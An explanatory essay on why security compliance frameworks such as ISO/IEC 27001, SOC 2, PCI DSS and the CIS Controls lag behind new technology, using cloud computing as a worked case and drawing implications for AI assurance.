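# How compliance frameworks lag new technology, and what that implies for AI assurance

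## What compliance frameworks are and what a certificate says

A security compliance framework is a published list of safeguards, with rules for judging whether an organisation has them in place. Companies use these frameworks to show customers, insurers and regulators that they protect data properly, usually by paying an outside assessor to examine them and report the result in writing. Framework owners revise the frameworks only every few years, and technology changes in between, so at any given time some companies hold valid certificates while running on systems the list does not mention. This happened with cloud services, mobile devices and containers (packages that bundle a program with everything it needs to run), and AI systems now raise the same problem.

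For example, the file-storage company Dropbox (2014) announced on 27 October 2014 that its business product had obtained certification to ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security. Most of its users' files were then on Amazon's servers. Dropbox had traditionally relied on Amazon's S3 storage service (Clancy, 2016, *Here's The Secret to Dropbox's Massive Storage Scale*), and it finished moving 500 petabytes onto its own machines only in October 2015 (Business Insider, 2016, *Dropbox had a 'no mistakes' policy with a ticking clock*). Amazon's cloud had held its own certificate since November 2010 (AWS, 2010). The 2013 edition of the standard, which was current when Dropbox made its announcement, had no control specifically for cloud services. One first appeared in the edition of 25 October 2022, almost eight years after the announcement, and ANSI's *ISO/IEC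 27001:2013 & ISO/IEC 27001:2022 Comparison* marks it "New".

None of this broke a rule, and a few definitions help explain why. A control is a safeguard an organisation should have, such as a regular review of who has access to a system. A control catalogue is a published list of controls, or of criteria that controls must satisfy, and a compliance framework adds the rules for assessing organisations against it. The core text is the part assessors test against, and the guidance around it is optional. Certification is a formal statement by a certification body that an organisation meets a standard. An attestation is an accountant's signed opinion on an organisation's description of its controls. AI assurance is evidence, checked by someone other than the builder, that an AI system or its developer meets stated requirements. ISO/IEC 42001, one of the main instruments of AI assurance, takes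 much of its structure from ISO/IEC 27001.

### Four frameworks

The Center for Internet Security (CIS), an American non-profit, publishes the CIS Controls, a prioritised list of defensive measures. Version 8, from 2021, has 18 controls containing 153 safeguards. According to Pylant's *18 is the New 20*, 56 safeguards make up "basic cyber hygiene" for every enterprise, a second group adds 74, and a third adds the last 23. Adoption is generally voluntary, and organisations usually assess themselves, so the result is their own record. CIS supplies a tool for tracking progress and comparing an enterprise with others in its industry. The record can still have some value as evidence, since CIS also offers a method for showing "due care", meaning that the organisation took reasonable precautions.

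The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission jointly own ISO/IEC 27001. Its main clauses set out how an organisation must run an information security management system, including how it assesses risks, decides what to do about them and reviews the results. Annex A of the 2022 edition lists 93 controls, of which 37 are organisational, 8 concern people, 14 are physical and 34 are technical. Companies adopt the standard voluntarily, often because customers want it. A certification body checks the company and issues a certificate a few pages long, and an accreditation body checks the certification body. Dropbox's *Complying with standards and regulations* explains that EY CertifyPoint in the Netherlands certified the company and that the Dutch Accreditation Council accredits EY CertifyPoint. Other countries recognise EY CertifyPoint's certificates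 because the council belongs to an international forum of accreditors.

SOC 2 comes from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). The Journal of Accountancy links the origin of SOC reports to the growth of outsourcing, including to cloud providers. The Trust Services Criteria used in SOC 2 cover five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Only security is compulsory. The criteria are general, and each company designs its own controls to meet them. Pierce, a longtime auditor, notes in *What Is SOC 2 Compliance?* (2026) that two valid reports can therefore look very different. *Trust Services Criteria (TSCs) for SOC 2 Reports* (Colby, 2023) counts 61 criteria and almost 300 "points of focus", which suggest what a suitable control might include. The AICPA's *Trust Services Criteria* (2020) does not require anyone to assess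 whether a company addresses each point. No law requires a SOC 2. An independent accounting firm examines the company and issues an attestation report, typically of 50 to 150 pages, rather than a certificate, although people often describe companies as "SOC 2 certified".

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) leaves its users the least choice. It has 12 principal requirements, each with detailed sub-requirements and testing procedures, for anyone who handles payment card data or could affect its security. The PCI Security Standards Council owns the text, and Schellman's *PCI Compliance FAQ* (2022) lists the six card networks that take part: American Express, Discover, JCB, Mastercard, UnionPay and Visa. The council does not enforce the standard. Under the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), the card brands and the acquirers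 (the banks that process card payments for merchants) decide who must comply and who must prove it. Smaller merchants may be able to fill in a questionnaire themselves, while larger ones may need an assessor on site, according to PYMNTS's *Beyond The Buzzword*. A full assessment produces a detailed Report on Compliance, which the company may keep confidential, and a shorter Attestation of Compliance, which service providers share with customers. (The word "attestation" there is PCI's own usage and does not imply an accountant's opinion.)

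The council also publishes more than 60 guidance documents, including one on cloud computing. Under the standard, these documents do not "supersede, replace, or extend" any requirement. Companion guidance is an official document that explains how existing controls apply to a new technology without changing the core text.

### An assessment, step by step

Companies usually share SOC 2 reports only with their customers and partners, but ANS Group, a hosting company in Manchester, has put one on its website. *Type 2 SOC 2* (2025) covers the year to 31 July 2025, and the auditor was A-LIGN Assurance.

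The report covers one system, ANS's managed hosting service, and only the security category. ANS runs part of that service on Microsoft's Azure cloud, but the report excludes Azure, and A-LIGN did not evaluate Microsoft's controls. ANS instead lists five controls that it assumes Microsoft operates, all for physical security at the data centre, and it reviews attestation reports from its suppliers. Auditors call this the carve-out method. The *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022) gives the alternative, which is to include the supplier's controls in the description. ANS also lists seven duties that fall to its customers, such as making their own disaster recovery plans. To assess the security of the whole service, a customer therefore also needs Microsoft's report and a review of its own operations.

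The next step is to select the controls, and the frameworks differ in who does this. In a SOC 2, the company's management selects them, and A-LIGN examined only the criteria and controls that ANS's management had specified. Under ISO/IEC 27001, the company writes a Statement of Applicability, which lists the controls it considers necessary, explains why it needs them, records whether it has implemented them and justifies omitting any control in Annex A. PCI DSS prescribes the requirements. A company that cannot meet a requirement as written because of a legitimate constraint may use a compensating control. For most requirements, a company may also design its own way of meeting the stated objective, and the assessor then has to devise the tests.

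The auditor then gathers evidence by asking staff, watching them work, inspecting documents and settings, and independently repeating procedures. Some of these methods give stronger evidence than others, as one small control at ANS shows. Employees are supposed to acknowledge the staff handbook and code of conduct every year. A-LIGN asked the Head of Compliance about this, then read the handbook, and noted no exceptions either time. But when it looked for the signed acknowledgements of 25 current employees, it found that none of them had acknowledged the documents.

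That third test relied on sampling, because assessors rarely check every employee, server or change. The PCI standard has unusually explicit rules for sampling. The assessor must draw the sample from the complete population, without influence from the company, and must pick different items at each assessment. The sample must represent every variant in use and be larger where the company has no standard process. The assessor must still cover every requirement, even when checking only a sample of servers or staff.

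A failed test becomes a finding, called an exception in SOC 2. ANS's management responded that gaps often arise from sickness and maternity leave, but that is unlikely to explain failures in all 25 cases tested. A-LIGN still gave an unmodified, or clean, opinion. That may well be reasonable for a missing handbook signature, since the opinion concerns whether the company met the criteria "in all material respects". Pierce reports that most SOC 2 reports carry a clean opinion and that many of those still contain a few exceptions. If the problems are serious, the auditor can qualify the opinion, issue an adverse one or, where evidence is lacking, decline to give any. PCI DSS is stricter about unfinished work. A control that the company has scheduled for later counts as not in place, and the assessor must check it again after the fix.

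The report combines statements by management and the auditor. ANS's report opens with management's assertion that its description of the system is accurate and its controls worked. The auditor's opinion comes next, followed by the description and then a list of the controls, with the test and result for each. This list fills more than 120 of the 145 pages. Management's replies to the exceptions come at the end, and the auditor gives no opinion on them.

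Finally, companies have to renew these documents, generally every year for a Type 2 SOC 2 report. ISO certificates run on a three-year cycle with surveillance audits in between. Amazon's auditors issued new ISO certificates in November 2019, at the start of a cycle, according to the AWS security blog. They reissued them a year later after a surveillance audit, and AWS's *2020 ISO certificates are here* reports that nine more services were added to the scope. A company can therefore bring new products under an existing certificate within a year, with no change to the standard.

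### Testing on a date and over a period

SOC 2 reports come in two types. In a Type 1, the auditor judges whether controls are suitably designed and in place on a specific date. In a Type 2, the auditor also tests whether they worked over a period, typically 3 to 12 months. Suppose a company has a rule that staff lose access to its systems within one day of leaving. A Type 1 requires only that the rule and a sensible procedure exist. For a Type 2, the auditor draws a sample from a list of everyone who left during the period and compares their leaving dates with the dates their accounts closed. In Pierce's example, 2 of 25 leavers kept access for about 9 and 16 days too long, which a Type 1 would probably not have revealed.

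Better evidence takes longer to gather. Pierce tells first-time clients to expect 2 to 4 months for a Type 1 and 6 to 12 for a Type 2. He doubts that three months of observation adds much to a Type 1, and his firm recommends at least six. Most large customers, and nearly all financial institutions, want a Type 2. PCI DSS makes a similar distinction. When a company first faces a requirement to do something every three months, the assessor needs to see only that it did so in the latest quarter and has procedures for continuing. In later years, the company must have done it at least four times.

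Both types describe the past. A-LIGN signed ANS's report on 13 October 2025, more than ten weeks after the examined period ended, and warned that controls may become inadequate "because of changes in conditions". A report does not cover a product launched even a day after the period ends.

### What the document asserts, and why people rely on it

An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate states only that a named part of an organisation runs a management system that conforms to the standard, which is less than many buyers assume. When Windows Azure obtained its certificate in 2011, Microsoft's *Windows Azure Achieves IS0 27001 Certification from the British Standards Institute* quoted a scope that covered computing, storage, virtual networks and virtual machines, in accordance with a dated Statement of Applicability. A reader who has not seen that statement does not know which controls the company chose.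 EY CertifyPoint's *Certificate*, issued later for Amazon Web Services, states that it is "not meant to express any form of assurance on the performance" of the organisation, given the limits of sampling.

When Amazon obtained its first certificate, the Forrester analyst Chenxi Wang told Network Computing that a fairly wide range of practices could qualify (*Amazon's EC2 Gains Key ISO Security Certification*, 2010). For example, the standard required a formal process for managing passwords but didn't specify what an adequate process was.

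This also resolves the Dropbox case. The 2013 edition stated that its list of controls was not exhaustive and that organisations might need others. A company that assessed its risks competently would have identified and addressed the risk of keeping its files on someone else's servers, whether or not Annex A had an entry for it. The certificate was evidence that Dropbox had a method for doing this, but much weaker evidence of how well Dropbox had applied the method to Amazon's cloud.

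People rely on these documents anyway, mostly because a bank cannot inspect hundreds of suppliers, and a supplier cannot host inspections by hundreds of customers. Many buyers accept a SOC 2 report in place of their own security questionnaire, and many require one in their contracts. Insurers that price cyber risk have a similar problem, since they must judge the security of companies they know mainly from paperwork. SOC 2 reports are also intended for regulators who understand the system and the limits of its controls.

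The arrangement depends on the assessor having done the work. Pierce recalls a client whose vendor had written its own "SOC 2", with a management statement and a list of controls but no auditor's opinion. More recently, the AICPA announced on its *System and Organization Controls* page that it was looking into anonymous allegations about a compliance vendor that offers SOC services.

Even an honest and thorough assessor works from the existing catalogue. In November 2010 the Network Computing article observed that PCI DSS made no provision for virtual machines or cloud computing, and inferred that, on the face of it, cloud environments could not comply. The same article reported that Amazon's cloud had just obtained its ISO certificate. Neither catalogue had a control written for the cloud, yet this gap seemed to rule out PCI DSS compliance and did not prevent ISO certification. What is a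 certificate or an attestation worth when the technology is newer than the catalogue behind it?

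## How a control catalogue is revised and how to measure the delay

How long a control catalogue stays behind the technology depends on how its owner revises it. Revisions go through roughly the same steps everywhere. Someone proposes a change, experts draft it, interested parties comment or vote, the owner publishes the new text, and assessors eventually stop accepting the old one. ISO and IEC have especially detailed rules for these steps.

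### From proposal to enforcement at ISO and IEC

Committees of countries, each represented by its national standards body, write ISO and IEC standards. Countries that undertake to participate actively are called P-members. Committee SC 27 is responsible for ISO/IEC 27001, and SC 42 for AI standards. Both follow the ISO/IEC Directives, which ISO/IEC (2026) reissued as one set of rules for the two organisations. The new rules took effect on 5 October 2026, according to a circular from ISO (2026).

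| Stage | Document | What has to happen | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary (optional) | Preliminary work item | A committee explores an idea, such as a technology that is still immature | 24 months at most |
| Proposal | New work item proposal | Two-thirds of the P-members voting approve, and at least four or five commit experts | 12-week ballot, or 8 if the chair decides |
| Preparatory | Working draft | The experts agree on a text | Until they reach consensus |
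| Committee | Committee draft | National bodies comment, and the chair judges whether there is consensus | 8 to 16 weeks for each draft |
| Enquiry | Enquiry draft | All national bodies vote and may send technical comments | 12 weeks |
| Approval | Final draft | National bodies vote again, with no further technical changes | 6 weeks |
| Publication | International Standard | The central office corrects errors and publishes | Within 6 weeks |

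A committee can usually decide to revise an existing standard without a proposal ballot. The remaining consultations and votes take 26 weeks if each happens once at its default length (8 for the committee draft, 12 for the enquiry and 6 for the final vote). In a three-year project, the committee therefore spends most of the time writing the text and dealing with comments, each of which it has to answer.

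ISO now automatically removes a project from its work programme if the project has not reached the approval stage within 36 months, although an International Standard can get one extension of up to 12 months. Committees used to choose between several tracks. An older ISO planning sheet shows a two-year accelerated track and a three-year default track.

Committees can publish some documents more quickly, but these have less standing than a standard. A committee can issue a Technical Specification when a subject "is still under development", or a Publicly Available Specification when the market needs a document urgently. A Publicly Available Specification needs only a simple majority in a single eight-week ballot, and it lapses after six years at most unless the committee converts it into another type of document. A committee can also publish a clarification of an existing standard, normally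 within four weeks of accepting the request, but a clarification cannot add or change a requirement.

A standard also has to come up for review. From May 2027, each document will carry a "stability date", until which users can expect it to stay the same. For a first edition, this is at most five years away. The committee may then confirm the text unchanged for up to 12 more years, as many times as it likes. It may also begin a revision at any point before the date, without waiting for the review.

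A certified company does not have to act as soon as a new edition is published. Certification bodies first have to switch to the new edition, and the accreditation bodies that supervise them have to check that they can. The International Accreditation Forum's *Transition Requirements for ISO/IEC 27001:2022* (2023) set the timetable for the edition published on 25 October 2022. Accreditation bodies had until 30 April 2023 to get ready and until 31 October 2023 to move the certification bodies to the new edition. New certificates did not have to use it until 30 April 2024, so for 18 months after publication a company could still obtain its first certificate against the 2013 text. The last certificates under that text ended on 31 October 2025.

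Suppose a technology appears the day after a committee publishes a first edition, and the committee waits for the scheduled review. The review comes five years later, the revised text can take up to four more years to reach its final vote, and certified companies take another three to switch to the new edition. The total delay can reach about 12 years even if everyone meets their deadlines.

The first amendment to ISO/IEC 22989, SC 42's standard on AI concepts and terminology, is an example of a smaller revision. The standard came out in 2022, and the amendment covers generative AI, the kind that produces text, images and other content. In ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions from the 13th SC 42 Plenary* (2024), the committee changed the amendment's timeframe to 36 months, with a committee consultation on 26 October 2025 and publication on 26 October 2026. The committee then moved faster than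 planned. The enquiry vote, which comes after the consultation, closed on 18 November 2025 (ISO/IEC, 2025). Since the vote lasts 12 weeks, it must have opened in August, before the planned consultation date. National and regional adoption can add more time. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2025) lists 17 March 2027 as the publication date for the European version.

Taking three years to add some definitions is not unusual. At the same meeting, SC 42 moved three other AI projects to 36 months. Another committee did the same in 2024 for a directory of trade data, because the project leader thought 24 months was too short (ISO/TC 154's *change of development period for ISO 7372(UNTDED)* (2024)).

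### How the other owners do it

The card industry's PCI Security Standards Council has fewer voters and no national ballots. Under its *Standards Development Policy* (2026), working groups of representatives from its member companies, chiefly the card networks, draft the standards. Merchants, banks, assessors and others can respond to requests for comments, and the council gives at least 14 days' notice of each round (*At a Glance*, 2021). One round, on a draft of PCI DSS version 4.0, ran for just over seven weeks, from 23 September to 13 November (*What to Know Before Participating in a PCI SSC RFC*). A major revision then needs approval from the Management Committee and the Executive Committee, both made up of the member companies' representatives, and from a Board of Advisors drawn from the wider industry. The policy defines a major revision partly as one with "significant updates to address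 technology changes or current threats".

The council's special interest groups are a separate, faster channel. Participating companies help choose the topics, and the groups mostly produce guidance. For example, the 2021 group worked on containers, and Malone (2022) announced its guidance in *New Information Supplement* on 9 September 2022.

The public part of an AICPA revision can be very short. The institute's Assurance Services Executive Committee published an exposure draft (a draft for public comment) of new Trust Services Criteria on 19 September 2016. The final version was in the AICPA's guide by January 2017, about four months later, according to IAS Plus' *AICPA Proposed Revision of Trust Services Criteria* (2017). The AICPA can also respond quickly to a new technology by mentioning it in a point of focus and leaving the criteria alone, but points of focus are optional, so an organization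 can ignore the addition without failing an audit.

CIS relies on volunteers and partner organisations. For version 8, the Cloud Security Alliance advised on cloud security, SAFECode contributed heavily to the control on application software, and the training company SANS sat on the editorial panel (CIS, 2021). NIST, the American government's standards agency, publishes drafts for public comment and then decides on the final text without an outside vote.

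The dates below suggest that a light procedure does not guarantee a quick revision, even at CIS. One might expect CIS to be the fastest of the five because it needs neither a vote of countries nor the consent of the card networks.

### Why it takes years

Committees often wait because a control should describe a safeguard that works, and in the first years of a technology nobody yet knows which safeguards do. The Directives allow for this by letting preliminary work items cover technologies "not yet sufficiently mature" for a target date. The formal project may therefore start years after the technology appears, and a 36-month limit does not shorten that wait.

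Then the drafters have to agree, and many of them work for competitors. The Directives define consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition" on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. It does not require unanimity, and opponents have no veto, but the chair has to hear them and try to resolve the dispute. The voting rules are also stricter than they look. An enquiry draft needs two-thirds of the P-members' votes, and no more than a quarter of all votes cast may be negative. If 20 P-members vote and nobody else does, 14 votes in favour clear the first threshold, but the 6 against are 30% of the total and the draft fails. (Abstentions do not count, nor do negative votes without technical comments.)

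A long-time member of SC 27, writing in ISO27001security's *Updated ISO/IEC Directives*, thinks agreement is particularly hard to reach in fast-changing fields such as AI security and where commercial competition is intense. The writer, who admits to a "somewhat cynical or jaundiced" view, expects the new deadlines to give national bodies another way to obstruct projects they dislike, since they could raise side issues until the time runs out. The rules are two months old, so there is no record yet to test this prediction against.

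Much of the work is also voluntary, and experts usually have other jobs. National bodies have to find enough of them. A proposal that wins its vote still fails if too few countries commit people to it, although the proposer can ask for a further four-week ballot to find more. Plenary meetings are infrequent. In April 2024 SC 42 set up a group on AI and sustainability and asked it to report to the next plenary, in October.

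Some documents cannot be updated until others are finished. Annex A of ISO/IEC 27001 takes its controls from ISO/IEC 27002, which explains how to implement each one, so SC 27 had to finish the 2022 edition of ISO/IEC 27002 before it could update Annex A. It first prepared the update as an amendment, but the 2013 edition of ISO/IEC 27001 already had two corrections. The International Accreditation Forum explains that the limit on separate changes to one standard therefore made a new edition necessary. The new edition also had to adopt the common structure that ISO requires of all its management-system standards. The AICPA similarly relied on another body's work. Its 2016 draft reorganised the criteria around an internal control framework that COSO had revised in 2013.

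Overlap between projects can also delay a standard. In 2024, a committee on software engineering proposed a standard for testing machine learning systems. SC 42 objected that it overlapped with a document already in development, and asked for the proposal to be stopped or moved to a group that the two committees ran jointly.

The remaining causes arise after publication. Assessors have to learn the new text. For ISO/IEC 27001:2022, each audit team had to know all 93 controls and how companies implement them. Eleven were new and 24 were mergers of older ones. Certification bodies could not certify anyone against the new edition until accreditation bodies had confirmed that they had this competence.

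Certified companies also need notice, because they have to compare their controls with the new list, update their Statement of Applicability and fit in another audit. The audit is small, adding at least half a day to a recertification or one day to a surveillance visit, and the International Accreditation Forum said the new edition's effect on companies "need not be significant". Companies still get 36 months, most likely because ISO certificates run for three years, so every company goes through a recertification during the transition and can combine the two audits. This is convenient for everyone who holds or issues a certificate, but people who rely on certificates get no say in the timetable and have to check for three years which edition a certificate refers to.

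### Guidance lag, text lag and binding lag

"The framework was ten years late" could mean several things, so it helps to measure three dates from the technology's commercial release.

- Guidance lag runs to the framework owner's first companion guidance on the technology.
- Text lag runs to the technology's first explicit appearance in the core text.
- Binding lag runs to the date when every assessed organisation must meet the new core text.

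If a technology went on sale on date *R*, and the catalogue's owner published guidance on date *G*, changed the core text on date *T* and made the change compulsory from date *B*, then the lags are *G* − *R* (guidance), *T* − *R* (text) and *B* − *R* (binding). The difference between the binding lag and the text lag is *B* − *T*, the transition period, which does not depend on the technology. For anything that first appeared in ISO/IEC 27001 in 2022, the transition period is three years and a few days.

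Immature practice can lengthen all three measures of delay. The need for consensus and the dependence of documents on one another mostly delay the text, since guidance usually needs fewer approvals. Time for retraining and notice affects only the binding date.

In measuring the delay, companion guidance counts only if the framework's owner publishes it, since consultants publish advice on a new technology almost immediately. A technology appears in the core text when a control, criterion or requirement mentions it, so a passing reference in an introduction does not count. The binding date can vary within one edition. PCI DSS, for example, contains "future-dated" requirements that become mandatory later than the rest, so its binding lag has to refer to a particular requirement.

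Text lag also depends on when in the revision cycle a technology is released. ISO/IEC 27001 had editions in 2013 and 2022. Even with the committee's full attention, a technology released in 2014 could not have been covered in a new edition for eight years, while a technology released in 2020 might have been covered after two. A single long lag is therefore weak evidence that a committee was slow. Long lags across several technologies and several catalogue owners would be much harder to explain by timing.

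### CIS and the cloud

Amazon opened EC2, its service for renting virtual servers by the hour, in August 2006. On 12 February 2019, CIS (2019) published a companion guide on applying its controls to cloud environments. Version 8 of the controls, which brought cloud technology into the core text, followed on 18 May 2021.

The guidance lag was about 12.5 years (August 2006 to February 2019), and the text lag was about 14.75 years (August 2006 to May 2021).

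These figures depend heavily on the starting date. Few companies had anything important on EC2 in 2006, and a catalogue meant for ordinary businesses arguably has no reason to cover a technology before they use it. A fairer count might start when use became common. No single date marks that point, but two events can approximate it. In November 2010 Amazon's cloud obtained its ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, so by then it had customers who wanted one. On 15 November 2011 the council behind PCI DSS announced that its participating organisations had voted cloud computing a priority topic for a special interest group, in an election with close to 500 votes (PCI Security Standards Council's *Cloud computing, e-commerce security, and risk assessment voted priority issues* (2011)). By that point merchants and banks were asking a framework owner for help.

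| Start of the count | Guidance lag (years) | Text lag (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon opens EC2, August 2006 | 12.5 | 14.75 |
| Amazon's cloud obtains its ISO certificate, November 2010 | 8.25 | 10.5 |
| PCI participants vote for cloud guidance, November 2011 | 7.25 | 9.5 |

Moving the start date later by a little over five years cuts the guidance lag by more than 40% and the text lag by more than a third. Neither later date is based on how many companies used the cloud. A stricter test, such as use by half of all companies, could shorten the lags much further. If companies reached that level after May 2021, the text lag would be negative.

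So a lag figure means little without its starting date. Commercial release is the better starting date for comparisons because anyone can look it up and it applies to every technology in the same way. Adoption is closer to what a critic of slow frameworks cares about, which is how many organisations were using the technology without specific controls for it. Even by the shortest of the three counts, CIS took more than seven years to publish guidance. The new text came two years and three months after the guidance, an interval that doesn't depend on the starting date.

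CIS has no binding lag in this example, because adoption is voluntary and no date exists by which every company must move to version 8. A customer's contract or a law might set a deadline, but only for the companies it covers. When CIS released version 8, it pointed out that the controls had featured in state cybersecurity statutes in Ohio and Utah. Recording the missing figure as zero would be a mistake, because it would imply that every company had to comply on the day Amazon opened EC2.

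### "Not named" and "not covered"

Companies could still have had relevant controls during the 14-year text lag, because many controls are technology-neutral, meaning that they avoid naming a technology so that they can apply to ones not yet invented. For example, a requirement to review who has access to a system applies to a rented server as well as to one on the company's premises. The 2019 CIS guide relies on this idea. It discusses how a cloud customer should interpret each existing top-level control and anything that differs from ordinary IT.

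How much the missing name matters depends on what is wrong with the existing rules. In 2007 the legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses classified the problems that technological change causes for law, and her classification carries over well to control catalogues. A new activity may need a rule where none exists, or it may be unclear whether an existing rule applies. A rule may also cover things it was never meant to cover, or miss things it should include. Finally, a rule may be obsolete because the thing it regulates has disappeared or the reason for it has gone.

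Suppose a control requires a company to keep a list of all its servers but doesn't specify whether a virtual server that exists for ten minutes counts. Companion guidance can settle this uncertainty in a sentence. If such servers do count and the company creates thousands a day, the control covers too much and someone will have to rewrite it. If the catalogue has no control on dividing security duties between a company and its cloud provider, guidance can recommend one, but an assessor still has nothing to test against.

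Guidance lag is therefore the better measure when the problem is uncertainty, and text lag is better when a control is missing. Another weakness of neutral wording is that it works only if the company and the assessor both notice that the old words cover the new technology. Network Computing's reading of PCI DSS in 2010 shows how easily people can miss this.

### The case for waiting

Scholars of law and technology have long argued that rules lag behind what they regulate, which they call the pacing problem. They say technology is speeding up while the law, if anything, is slowing down. Legislatures are often in gridlock, regulators are tied up in procedure, and court cases take years. This leaves some activities under outdated rules and others under none. One common proposal is to rely more on private standards, which do not need an act of parliament. The cloud figures above weaken the case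 for that proposal, because CIS, a private body with a voluntary catalogue, still published its guide more than 12 years after EC2's release.

In 1980, David Collingridge described the underlying difficulty, now known as the Collingridge dilemma. Early in the life of a technology, it is easy to change course, but nobody can tell which changes will be necessary. By the time the harm is clear, the technology is so widespread that changing it is slow and expensive. A framework owner therefore has to choose between writing controls with little evidence and writing them after thousands of companies have built their systems.

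Writing a control too early and writing it too late both carry risks, and defenders of slow standards emphasise the first. An early control may be wrong, and once it is in a catalogue, companies spend money on it, assessors test for it and software vendors build it into their products. For years, for example, many organisations made their staff change passwords every few months, often to follow a security standard. NIST advised against routine changes in 2017 because people respond by choosing weaker passwords. By then the practice was widespread in policies and audit checklists, and removing it required another round of revisions.

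The SC 27 member quoted in ISO27001security expects that standards produced under the new deadlines may be less mature, because committees will have less time to resolve comments. The 24-month limit on preliminary work might also discourage ambitious projects, since a committee will want to be fairly sure of agreement before the 24 months begin.

This is a good argument for delaying detailed requirements, particularly expensive ones, but a much weaker one for delaying guidance. Nobody has to follow a companion guide, and its owner can replace a bad one without a transition period. ISO's interim specifications exist for the same reason. A framework owner can publish early advice, see which parts work and move those into the core text. CIS had a little over two years to do this between its guide and version 8.

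Waiting also assumes that practice will eventually settle. It did for cloud computing, probably before 2019, since Amazon had been through an ISO audit nine years earlier. AI may keep changing for longer than a revision takes. SC 42 began a second amendment to its terminology standard on 26 October 2025, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology*, three weeks before voting closed on the generative AI amendment.

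## How the frameworks took in cloud computing

Cloud computing means renting computing power, storage or finished software over a network instead of buying and running the machines. Many older controls were written for companies that owned their hardware, had a boundary between their network and everyone else's, and used their own staff to operate their safeguards. Customers of Amazon's EC2 could no longer assume that any of these conditions held. Even so, Amazon's cloud passed both an ISO audit and a PCI assessment in 2010, more than eleven years before either standard mentioned the cloud.

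### What the cloud broke

Assessors were used to visiting a company's data centre, but they could not inspect Amazon's. In 2009, Data Center Knowledge reported that an Amazon representative had advised a customer not to keep card data on EC2 or on S3, its storage service, because they were "not inherently PCI level 1 compliant". Level 1 is the strictest form of validation, for companies that handle the most transactions. A spokesperson then said that merchants could still comply, depending on how they used the service and whether they encrypted the data properly. Meanwhile, a rival, Terremark, was advertising its own cloud as certified.

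Providers had a reason to restrict auditors' access, since one customer's auditor might see another customer's data. In SC Magazine's *PCI council clarifies merchants cloud security obligations*, Bob Russo, then general manager of the PCI Security Standards Council, said a merchant might share a server with 50 or 100 other customers. He said contracts sometimes barred merchants from going through the information on that server.

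Sharing also blurred the network boundary. On a company's own premises, a firewall stands between its machines and everyone else's. In a public cloud, different customers' virtual servers can run on one physical machine, separated only by software (a hypervisor). The PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI DSS Cloud Computing Guidelines* (2013) therefore told companies to treat the provider's other customers as untrusted networks. If an assessor could not verify the separation, every customer's systems fell within the scope of any one customer's assessment. The council thought this would probably make compliance impossible to validate.

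The last problem was deciding which security duties belonged to the cloud provider and which to the customer. This division of duties, known as shared responsibility, depends on what the customer rents. With infrastructure as a service, such as EC2, the customer rents bare virtual servers and installs everything else. With platform as a service, the provider also runs the operating system and programming tools. With software as a service, the customer uses a finished application. In the same guidelines, the council gave an example of how responsibility for the 12 principal requirements of PCI DSS might be divided in each case.

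| Who carries out the requirement | Infrastructure | Platform | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer alone | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Provider alone | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Both | 9 | 11 | 4 |

When a company rents servers, few security duties pass entirely to the provider. In the council's example, only physical security does, and nine of the twelve requirements need work from both sides. Misunderstandings are therefore likely. A customer might assume that the provider installs all security updates, while the provider updates only its own infrastructure and expects the customer to maintain the operating system. Some providers also rely on other providers, as Dropbox did on Amazon, which adds another division of duties that the customer may not know about.

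Customers remain responsible for their data even when a cloud provider operates the safeguards. They can also make mistakes on a provider's well-run infrastructure, as the American bank Capital One did before its 2019 breach.

### One control: the list of assets

Security catalogues generally require an inventory of assets, because a company cannot update or monitor a machine it does not know it has. This was control A.8.1.1 in the 2013 edition of ISO/IEC 27001 and requirement 2.4 in version 3.2 of PCI DSS. A company with its own server room could keep a spreadsheet with the name, location and owner of each machine, and an assessor could check it by picking a few rows and finding those machines.

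Now suppose an online shop rents its servers, and software starts new ones when traffic rises and deletes them when it falls. The shop has 10 servers at night and 60 at midday, and several thousand come and go over a year. A spreadsheet listing the servers would be wrong within minutes. The assessor also has trouble drawing a sample from the complete population, because most of those servers no longer exist. The council raised this difficulty in 2013, when it asked how an assessor should choose a sample size if systems "can appear and disappear in minutes".

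The PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI SSC Cloud Computing Guidelines* (2018) proposed logging each time software creates or deletes a server, so that the company can reconstruct its inventory for any past moment. The company should also be able to list everything running now, so that the assessor can compare that list with the log. The assessor then examines the template from which the software copies each server, and the rules for when to start one. If the template is secure and nobody can alter it without approval, the copies should start out secure too. But a mistake in the template appears in every copy, so the council wanted penetration tests (authorised attempts to break in) to cover the automation as well as the servers.

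The two sides also track different assets. The provider has to track the physical machines, which its customers never see, while the shop tracks its virtual servers. A company that only uses finished software may have little to record beyond the service itself, its user accounts and the data it stores there.

This required only guidance on how to carry out and check the existing duty, not a new control. But the council didn't publish its method until April 2018, almost 12 years after EC2 opened.

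### How Amazon passed

Amazon announced its ISO/IEC 27001 certificate on 16 November 2010. Amazon's *Independent audit verifies that AWS meets detailed standards for security best practices* (2010) listed EC2, S3 and the company's private-network service as in scope in every region where it operated. The news confused at least one specialist. CloudPundit's *Amazon, ISO 27001, and a correction* (2010) retracted an earlier post that had treated the detailed practices in ISO/IEC 27002 as part of what Amazon had to meet.

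The PCI result followed within weeks, although Network Computing had inferred that same month that cloud environments could not comply. An assessor sent Visa a full report on 30 November, and Amazon (2010) announced on 7 December that it had reached Level 1, the level for providers handling more than 300,000 transactions a year. AWS wrote in its blog post on the result that compliance on shared, virtual infrastructure had been "unthinkable" until recently.

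The standard had changed slightly since 2009. Version 2.0, published in late October 2010, gave some guidance on virtual machines, so Network Computing was already out of date on that point. According to AWS, it gave none on infrastructure that many customers share. The bigger change was that Amazon had commissioned an outside assessor to examine its infrastructure. Because the standard lacked guidance on sharing, Amazon and the assessor documented Amazon's own controls, including compensating controls, to show that customers could not reach one another's systems.

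This left a lot to one assessor's judgement. Rich (2010) pointed out in *What Amazon AWS's PCI Compliance Means to You* that another cloud provider might not pass, and that a failure of separation at Amazon could still expose card data. He described the sharing of infrastructure as "a huge political battleground behind the scenes" among the people working on the council's virtualisation guidance.

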